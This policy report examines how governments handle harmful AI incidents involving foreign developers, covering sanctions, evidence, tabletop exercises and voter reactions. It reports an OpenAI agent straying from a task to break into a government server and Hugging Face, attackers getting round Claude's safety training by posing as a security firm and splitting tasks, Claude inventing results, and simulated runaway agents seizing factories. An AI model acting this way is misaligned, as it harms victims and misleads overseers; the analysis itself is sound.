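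In a wider American order in 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' tools built on its models. The order is dated 24 July but became public only on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It covers DeepSeek and its affiliates, not Chinese AI in general, and national security systems fall under separate rules. Agencies could ask for an exception if, for example, removing a product would interfere with an essential task, and the department has to review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

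The department based the order on possible harms. DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the state extensive access to private companies' systems, so anything an official typed into the chatbot could reach Chinese intelligence. The department also said the models might contain malware, and cited research that found critical weaknesses in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

These arguments are stronger for some products than for others. The concern about data is a good reason to keep officials off an app that sends their questions to China. It is weaker for an American company's tool that runs a copy of the model on American servers, since the questions need not leave the country. To justify banning such a tool, the department has to argue that the model itself may be unsafe, and flaws in a phone app are poor evidence of that. Still, a purchasing ban needs less proof than a fine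 or a prosecution, since a government may reasonably decline to buy a product it is unsure about.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber security agency also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying through large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The purchasing order applies to only one of the six companies.

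None of these steps is a sanction on DeepSeek in the usual sense, because they do not freeze the company's money or forbid private Americans to use its models. The United States has gone much further against other Chinese technology companies, hundreds of which President Trump blacklisted in his first term. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* recalls that the telecommunications company ZTE nearly went bankrupt, while Huawei, cut off from Google's software, built its own phone operating system. Huawei's response is a reason to be cautious about repeating the policy, particularly with open-weight models, which users can keep running whatever happens to the developer.

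China's foreign ministry objected to the order as an "over-generalization of national security" and said it would protect its companies' rights. The ban probably did the government little political harm at home, because it inconveniences some officials and contractors but leaves households free to use the app. This is an inference rather than a finding about voters.

### Allies join a pact, and rivals discuss a hotline

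On 15 November 2026 the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that has worked since December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026).

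The signatories declare a shared interest in protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. It stresses cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which means each country keeps its own rules. Five proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience.

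The declaration does not name China, but Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that it refers to "hostile actors" who might steal or acquire sensitive technology. That language mainly concerns technology leaving the signatories' countries. A new American rule, released the same day, similarly aims to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Neither document settles what partners should do when a foreign model causes harm in one of their countries. The group on security and resilience could take up that question, but having a working group does not commit the partners to help.

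Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, criticised the pact, saying countries should not form exclusive groups or draw ideological lines over AI. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the group was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Even so, Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). The channel is meant to let each government warn the other of a serious incident before a misunderstanding becomes a security crisis. It could help if, for instance, an American company's AI agent hacked a Chinese ministry and Chinese officials suspected the US government.

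The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would use that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and share methods for testing advanced systems. President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, planned to meet there on 19 November.

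Such a channel needs more than an agreement to talk. In the Australian case, a warning took nine days to get from a mailbox to the Prime Minister's office, even though the company was cooperative and the two countries were allies. A message between Washington and Beijing could be delayed in the same way unless each side has staff who are always on duty, can recognise a serious incident and are allowed to wake somebody who can act. The channel would also depend on the company telling its own government promptly, and OpenAI did not tell Australia's government promptly.

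### Grok: regulators and threats from Washington

In the dispute over Grok in January 2026, governments had little trouble establishing what was happening, because users were sharing the chatbot's sexualised images publicly on X and the same owner controlled both. Australia had to wait for a confession, but Britain, Malaysia and Indonesia did not. They had to decide how much pressure to apply to a company that could change its product at any time.

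Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the service. Britain's step-by-step approach was slower, but it gave the company a chance to respond and kept the most disruptive measure in reserve.

The sharpest documented American threats were against Britain, which had not blocked anything. American officials may have thought a threat could still change Britain's decision. They may also have cared more about the example Britain would set for other European regulators, or have been continuing an older argument with Europe about free speech. Their public statements do not show which of these motives they had.

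Leaving the decision to Ofcom helped British ministers because they could tell voters that the legal process was under way and tell the US government that they were not directing it. It is unclear whether voters rewarded or punished anyone for this.

### An ally's company and a rival's company

Australia provides the closest comparison because the same government dealt with both a Chinese and an American AI company. It banned DeepSeek's app from official devices as a precaution, within weeks of the chatbot's release. When OpenAI's agent broke into a government server, Australia called the company's chief executive and began drafting a law. This at first seems like a double standard, because the precaution against DeepSeek was stricter than the response to OpenAI's breach.

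Some of the difference has practical reasons. Banning OpenAI's agent from official devices would not have stopped it, and Australia had good reason to talk to OpenAI because only the company could explain what its agent had done. The two responses addressed different dangers, so a fair test would need a Chinese company's agent to break into the same portal.

Trust would probably have made a difference if the company had been DeepSeek instead of OpenAI. One of the first things a journalist asked Albanese was whether a state was behind the intrusion, and Australia's understanding of it depended heavily on OpenAI's own records and technical briefing. If DeepSeek had sent the same email with the same explanation, Australian officials might well have doubted that the intrusion was an accident, and they would have had fewer ways of checking. A government can therefore treat an ally's company more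 gently without being biased, because it finds the company's account easier to believe, but it risks believing that account too readily.

Washington itself restricts Chinese technology and invites its partners to help protect their supply chains, so a partner that acts against a Chinese company can expect American approval, but one that acts against an American company may face an American threat. Both powers defend their own firms in rather similar terms. Beijing accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and Washington accuses its allies of censorship.

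So far these disputes have not stopped the allies from working together against shared rivals. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration ten months after the threats over X, and Australia signed it five days after announcing its plan to regulate American AI companies. Their signatures do not prove that the disputes did no damage, because each country had its own reasons for wanting secure supplies of chips. Australia's case is also a weak test so far, because its bill has not yet reached parliament and the United States has not had to react to an actual penalty against OpenAI.

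## How much does a government know when it has to decide?

A government often learns that something has gone wrong before it learns who is behind it. To choose a response, it needs to know what the AI system did, who is responsible, and whether more harm is coming. The victim can often work out what happened on its own network, but the foreign company that built the model may have the best evidence on everything else. In one set of simulated crises, players facing the same attack were ready to confront China or to ask for its help, depending on whom they blamed.

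### Where the evidence comes from

A hospital whose laboratory system has stopped working can see the damage, and its logs may show which computers the intruder reached. Firms that monitor its network and its staff's devices can also see how the intruder moved around and what data it accessed. Neither the hospital nor these firms can see the instructions given to an AI model. They therefore struggle to prove that an AI was involved at all, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper based on consultations with AI laboratories, security firms and others. Countries also lack an agreed standard for labelling an incident as AI-related, so two of them may record the same attack differently.

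A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see those instructions and the accounts they came from. Its records may show whether a person ordered the attack or an agent strayed from a harmless task, and which other organisations are being targeted. The table lists what each party is likely to know.

| | What the system did | Who is responsible | Whether more harm is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
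| Victim | Damage and traces on its own network | Addresses the attack came from, which may be rented or stolen | Whether the intruder still seems to be inside |
| Security firms | The intruder's movements and the data it touched | Similarities to earlier attacks | Signs of the same attack on other customers |
| Developer running its own model | Instructions and actions that passed through the model | Accounts, and whether a person gave the order | Other targets of the same accounts |
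| Developer of an open-weight model | Almost nothing after release | Almost nothing after release | Almost nothing after release |
| Intelligence agencies | Sometimes a view from inside the attacker's network | Intercepted messages and informants | A hostile government's plans, if they have access |

A developer has incomplete information about an attack. It can see only how its own models are used, and attackers may use several. The Paris Peace Forum describes a grey market in which middlemen open accounts under false pretences and resell access, so an account may lead investigators to a reseller instead of the attacker. Malicious users are also moving to open-weight models, whose use no developer monitors. Finally, a developer's records are useful only once it reviews them, which OpenAI was slow to do in the Medicare case.

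Governments outside the United States have a further difficulty, because an American company may hold much of the evidence about an attack on their territory. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that the European Union should develop real-time monitoring and depend less on American models. Monitoring would help Europe notice an attack sooner, but it would not reveal the prompts that somebody had entered into an American company's model.

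A government may have very little time to gather any of this information. The Paris Peace Forum cites a review of more than 750 serious incidents in which the fastest intruders took a median of 72 minutes to go from first access to stealing data. Investigations usually take days or weeks, so a government will often be deciding how to limit or respond to harm that has already happened.

### A victim that did not know its attacker

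The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, shows how evidence can be divided between the victim of an attack and the developer of the AI behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire intrusion. Hugging Face had analysed the attack with its own AI tools and could name the kinds of data and credentials involved. But it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and it had already reported the intrusion to the police. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on its models.

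OpenAI had not known either. According to a timeline that Willison summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity in their own systems and began cancelling stolen credentials. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its own, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

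Neither company's evidence was enough by itself, and the two companies combined it almost by chance. A government that had to respond between 16 and 20 July would have known that an AI agent had attacked an important company, but would have had no good way to rule out that a hostile state was behind it. The company responsible was in a friendly country and willing to help, but didn't know it was responsible.

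The public account kept changing even after that. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that a detailed reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customers' content, and that later edits corrected how long the attack had lasted. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its statement about the involvement of outside parties. Dubach thinks the first notice was suitably cautious because it described the investigation as unfinished. A minister who had announced penalties based on that notice might have had to revise them more than once.

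### GTG-1002: an accusation that began with a company

In September 2025 Anthropic identified a group of attackers and, at the same time, linked it to a foreign government. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002, used the programming agent Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The attackers got round the model's safety training by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

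Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them, worked with the authorities, and told affected organisations where it thought appropriate. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report explains in detail how they worked but gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Beijing denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus". Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep its evidence private, since publishing it could teach the attackers what to hide next time, but without that evidence outsiders have to rely on the company's word.

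Anthropic had much stronger evidence about what Claude had done, because it had the records. The records still needed checking, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its own statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total at its peak, often several per second.

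It was harder to tell whether the danger was over. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and there were signs that the group had passed its access to some networks to other teams. Closing the accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks, so the victims still had to search their own systems.

A government could reasonably have warned companies and agencies on the basis of Anthropic's report alone, since a warning would have been useful whether or not the attackers worked for Beijing. Before imposing sanctions on a Chinese agency, officials would have wanted to see the underlying evidence or confirm the accusation through their own intelligence services. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people understand such attacks, because it sells AI for cyber defence, and its report argues that Claude's abilities are crucial to it. This is no reason to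 think the accusation false, but a government that repeated it without checking would be easy to accuse of acting on an American company's behalf.

Companies continue to do this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The company largely decides what is appropriate, unless a law requires it to report.

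### Three suspects and three incompatible responses

These real cases provide little evidence of how leaders would behave if people were dying, so researchers have simulated crises. RAND runs the largest series. Girven, who works on it, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. In a typical run, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. They receive a briefing, discuss what to recommend, and then learn how the crisis has developed.

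*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

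During the first half, the players' advice depended on who or what they suspected. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an uncontrolled AI was to blame, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

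The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on network security, so it would have to guess whether China or a runaway agent was responsible. If it wrongly blamed China, it would threaten the country whose help it needed most. If it mistook a Chinese attack for the work of a runaway agent, it might share details of its defences with the attacker.

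The players also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate, which the name of the model's developer alone would not have told them.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, built similar doubts into an exercise in Washington in April 2025, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Players received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all.

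### Doubt can make leaders cautious or aggressive

Some evidence suggests that leaders hold back when they are unsure of the facts. A report on simulated cyber crises that did not focus on AI, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One player described the dilemma: "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

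Smith and colleagues report the opposite effect in Robot Insurgency, where not knowing whether more attacks were coming made players more inclined to respond aggressively and to take preventive measures, even very disruptive ones. The two findings are compatible, because leaders may hesitate to strike when they do not know whom to target, but may feel unable to wait if they fear another attack is imminent. An attack by an unknown AI system is likely to create both kinds of doubt at once, and the exercises do not show which would influence leaders more.

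Players' beliefs about a technology's importance also affected how aggressive a response they favoured. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task, within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has built AGI first and asks for government support. In the six runs described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, including steps that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about the dangers of the technology itself were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

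In Two Moonshots, nobody had attacked anyone and the players knew which country and company they were dealing with, but they had no way to judge whether the technical claims were true. The same problem would be more dangerous for a government considering a preventive attack, because it would be using force based on a forecast.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants. A central question was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The choice depends partly on whether a government can identify those people, because it can restrict a model without knowing who will misuse it next but can act against a particular group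 only if it knows which group to look for. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would let them detect the next outbreak even if they never learned who had caused the last one.

### When the state has backed the developer

The European exercises were set in the developer's own country. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer.

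The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time discussing what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not reliably test the model themselves. They had to depend on whatever risk assessment the developer chose to give them, and the developer had reasons to play down the danger.

Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had supervised it badly, and damaging an asset that ministers had presented as strategically important. These domestic reasons not to act have little to do with voters' attitudes to foreign conflict. If the country under attack asks for help, it may get a slow or defensive answer from ministers who are protecting their reputations, even if those ministers had no part in the attack.

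Halfway through, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer and much of their hope of monitoring misuse. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Sharing it widely would warn more potential victims but could reveal to an attacker how much the government knew. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

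Some of these problems are fairly easy to remedy. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. A government buying a model can insist on access to incident records before it signs the contract, when the company has most reason to agree.

### An opponent that benefits from confusion

An attacker may create uncertainty on purpose. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran an exercise with members of two US House committees. The members played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The scenario was set in 2027, with Chinese forces in effect quarantining Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, describes how each side distributed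 a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The agent repeatedly attacked whatever the Americans had left exposed. It first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, and by the third move it was targeting the data that logistics software uses to schedule cargo. Little of the damage needed to be permanent, because in the scenario Beijing wanted to slow the movement of American forces and put domestic political pressure on the administration. Leaders in Washington, meanwhile, tried to work out whether they were seeing a signal, preparations for war or the start of an attack.

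If real attackers think this way, waiting for certainty helps them, because they want the target to delay. Acting quickly on weak evidence could also help them if it divided the target's voters or allies. But the agent is poor evidence of what China would do, because its designers chose the material it learned from and the token rule rewarded attacks on undefended targets.

### How far to trust simulated crises

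The exercises are better at showing what governments have failed to prepare than at predicting what governments would do. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness".

The groups were small, and most of the players were not officials. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former members of the US government and 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND picked many of the officials because of their interest in AI or their agency's work on it, so they may have taken an AI threat more seriously than a real cabinet would.

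The scenarios partly determine the findings. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond, so they predictably wanted to know who was responsible. Likewise, the European officials worried about a state-backed developer because their scenario included one. The Robot Insurgency players' incompatible plans are more informative, because the organisers had not written those into the story.

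No real voters took part, and no player could lose an election. Players discussed the public's reaction in only two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, and they could only guess at it. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. All the Robot Insurgency players were also on the American side, so no foreign government could surprise them by refusing to help.

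The organisers also shaped the published findings. A notetaker recorded each Robot Insurgency discussion, including needs that the players only implied, and RAND analysts then picked out the main issues. The report seldom gives the number of people who held a view. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the runs harder to compare. A need that came up in all four runs is probably worth taking seriously, but a government cannot use the number of runs to estimate how likely its own ministers are to react in the same way.

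### What to do before the culprit is known

Some measures make sense whoever is to blame. The Robot Insurgency players called these "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The name is a little optimistic. A government can take these measures without knowing who is responsible, but they can still be harmful mistakes. Disconnecting a data centre may also cut off a hospital that relies on it, and isolating one in another country normally needs that country's consent. The players doubted that the US government could shut down selected systems at short notice. It did not know exactly which ones were vulnerable, and it would have needed the cooperation of the companies that made or ran them,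 some of which were foreign.

Defending one's own networks is easier to justify. The Paris Peace Forum points out that a defender in the middle of an intrusion rarely needs to know whether a machine wrote the malicious code, because the urgent task is to find and contain it. Some of this defence may have to be automatic. Breaking Defense reports on a US Army exercise in which an adversary's AI adapted its attacks, arguably too fast for people to keep up.

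Governments can also warn the people most at risk. The European officials found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general alarm or silence. A warning can describe the weakness and how to fix it without accusing anyone, so governments need not withdraw it if they first suspect a hostile state and later suspect a careless company instead.

It makes sense for officials to contact every plausible source of evidence at the same time. They can ask developers, including those who believe they weren't involved, to search their records for the attack and preserve what they find. In July 2026, such a request might have led OpenAI to its own agents sooner. Officials can also ask the governments of the countries where the servers are located to search for and preserve records.

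Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs also thought it would help to have a private channel to Beijing ready before a crisis, much like the one the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. They wanted it mainly for dealing with an uncontrolled AI, but even if China were a suspect, Washington could use it to ask whether Chinese networks were under attack too. Washington would have to treat the answers with suspicion and avoid revealing its own weaknesses.

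Sanctions, countermeasures and armed force have to be aimed at someone. A government can keep these options open while it investigates by starting with defence, warnings and requests for evidence. It can then truthfully tell the public that it is acting, without naming a culprit it may later have to clear. Whether waiting for more evidence is worthwhile depends on how fast the harm is growing.

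## Do voters punish leaders for acting or for standing aside?

Voters punish leaders for both. In survey experiments, people disapprove of leaders who make a threat and then back down, and many disapprove of leaders who threaten force at all. Most of this research concerns military crises between states, so it is a better guide to a confrontation with a hostile government than to a dispute with a foreign company. There is less evidence on cyberattacks, and hardly any on how voters would judge a leader's response to a harmful AI system from abroad.

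### How a political risk can make a threat believable

Threats are easy to make, so an adversary has reason to doubt them. In Fearon's model, audience costs make public threats more credible because a leader who does not mean to act is less likely to risk those costs by threatening in public.

A public threat can also change what the leader wants to do. Suppose a government would lose 6 points of popularity by conceding a dispute and 10 by fighting, so it would rather concede. If it would lose another 5 points for conceding after a public threat, conceding would lose it 11 in total, and it would rather fight. An adversary who understands this may give way. But as Snyder and Borghard explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), both leaders in Fearon's model may commit themselves before either knows how determined the other is. They can then end up at war over something that neither initially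 thought worth a war.

Only the extra 5 points are an audience cost. Fearon treats the first 6 separately because a leader incurs them by losing the dispute, whether or not she has threatened anyone.

Fearon expected democracies to gain most from audience costs, because their voters can remove a leader. He also expected democracies to bluff less often than dictatorships and to settle crises in fewer steps.

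### Testing the idea on voters

Audience costs are hard to find in real disputes. If they are large, sensible leaders will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so researchers will have few cases of voters punishing a leader for backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that this problem led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

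Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used a fictional crisis to test how voters react. He told more than 1,000 American adults that one country had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. About a third of the people who read the first version disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with about half of those who read the second, a gap of 16 percentage points.

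Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and military strength, and the American interests at stake, and found audience costs under a wide range of conditions. Some participants read that the president had escalated before backing down. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) points out that this raised the audience cost only if fighting had already begun. A display of force beforehand made no clear difference, which fits poorly with a model in which leaders raise the stakes step by step.

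A third of the people who read about the president staying out disapproved, even though he had kept his word. This suggests that a leader who promises nothing will still upset some voters by staying out. It does not show how much approval a leader loses by staying out, because Tomz did not ask a comparable group about a president who had sent troops and saved the country.

### Hawks and doves

To separate inconsistency from belligerence, Kertzer and Brutger added a scenario in which the president made the threat and then followed through. The difference in approval between this president and one who backed down measures how much voters punish inconsistency, and the difference between him and one who stayed out measures how much they punish belligerence.

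The table uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. The public in this example is split evenly between doves, who dislike using force, and hawks, who are readier to use it.

| | Doves | Hawks | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of staying out | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Approve of threatening and fighting | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Approve of threatening and backing down | 40% | 48% | 44% |
| Belligerence cost | 26 points | −10 points | 8 points |
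| Inconsistency cost | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| Total | 30 points | 2 points | 16 points |

In this example, hawks mind an empty threat a good deal, but they also like the threat, so a simple comparison between staying out and backing down would make it look as if they hardly mind. Doves mostly dislike the idea of fighting, and the same comparison would make that look like great concern for consistency.

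Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalties leaders face vary considerably with their supporters. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer found a similar division over the country's reputation: hawks worried that inconsistency would damage it, while doves worried just as much about the damage from belligerence and intervention. A leader with hawkish supporters therefore risks more by abandoning a threat than by making it, and the reverse is true for a leader with dovish supporters.

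Voters may also take an abandoned threat as a sign that the leader is incompetent. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) found in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* that perceived incompetence accounted for more of the punishment than concern for the nation's reputation. If so, a leader might limit the damage by showing that backing down was sensible.

Voters could care a great deal about how competently their government handles an AI incident. Australians may have no firm view on how tough their government should be with OpenAI but still think badly of officials who took nine days to pass on a warning. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

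### Have voters trapped real leaders?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats specific enough for voters to notice if they backed down. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what would happen, when, or what exactly would trigger it. Those who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always intended to fight anyway.

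Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs seemed to play a part, the public had wanted a tough policy before the leader threatened anything, so it is hard to tell whether voters resented the broken threat or the weak policy. A leader can also damage the country's reputation by ignoring a challenge, even if she has never said how she would respond.

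Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and reached a similarly sceptical conclusion. One of Fearon's own examples was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television. Trachtenberg found little sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given much weight to American domestic politics. The political risk a leader takes can make her threat more believable only if her adversary notices it.

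Defenders of the theory can reply that the strongest cases are missing from the historical record. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point out that an opponent who expects a leader to be bound by her threat may concede before a crisis begins, so historians would find only the disputes in which the threat was weaker. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because empty threats make bad policy. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to estimate the hidden audience costs by fitting a model of repeated disputes to data on countries' behavior. Their estimates depend on how well that model describes leaders' decisions.

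Takei and colleagues tested whether people in a threatened country recognise the political risk a foreign leader takes by making the threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country objected to a US military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others he made no threat. Participants thought an empty threat would lower the leader's approval among his own people by 28.6 percentage points. Before learning how the dispute ended, they also considered an attack more likely if he had threatened one, by 21.8 points if he led a democracy and 23.7 points if he led a dictatorship.

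The small difference between the two kinds of government was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not support the idea that democracies make more believable threats. It does suggest that ordinary people can recognise the political risk another leader faces. But a head of government such as Khrushchev, with intelligence reports and long experience of an opponent, may judge a threat differently. If Britain threatens to block a chatbot, the technology company that owns it may care less about the prime minister's popularity than about whether a court would approve the block.

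### Ways out of a threat

Leaders who make threats can often lose less support for dropping them if they explain why. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012), a fictional president who said new information had changed his view of the crisis lost much less support than one who gave no such reason. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that saying the retreat was in America's interest also reduced the loss of support. Both experiments matter for AI incidents because the facts often change. A prime minister who threatened sanctions because a hostile state seemed to have attacked could reasonably drop the threat after learning that a friendly company's AI agent was responsible.

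Leaders can also substitute a milder measure for the one they threatened. Lin-Greenberg's *Backing Up, Not Backing Down* (2019) found that voters punished a president less for abandoning a threatened invasion if he took a step such as air strikes or economic sanctions than if he did nothing. A government that has threatened to block a chatbot might similarly settle for a fine, although nobody appears to have tested how voters would react.

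Leaders risk even less public support when their threats are vague. Researchers told 1,001 Americans about a fictional crisis in which North Korea ignored a president's warning and killed more than 2,000 people with chemical weapons. When the president responded without nuclear weapons, he lost support if he had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, but not if he had warned only that all military options were open.

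Starmer's warning that his government would control Grok if X could not was vague. He set no deadline and did not say what control meant, so he could have claimed success after a fairly small change to the product. Albanese was more definite when he promised legal consequences for OpenAI, but his government later offered a law for future incidents instead. Snyder and Borghard describe promises of future action as a common way for leaders to soften a retreat, though it is unknown whether Australians saw the offer as one.

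### When the attack comes through a computer

People seem less eager to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that does similar damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) asked Americans about attacks that had comparable effects but used different means. Support for responding with force was markedly lower if the attackers had used computers. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a line in people's minds that makes a conflict less likely to spread from computers to physical violence.

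Voters' reluctance to answer cyberattacks with force can weaken when the attacks kill people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of fictional attacks on critical infrastructure. Only the cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained this better than fear did. A government might therefore face pressure to respond with force after a deadly attack, but probably not after a data theft.

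Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, gave about 2,000 Americans descriptions of cyberattacks that varied in several ways, including how certain investigators were about who was responsible. Participants were less willing to support retaliation when investigators were less certain. This gives a leader some political room to wait for evidence, although voters may be less patient if the attack is continuing.

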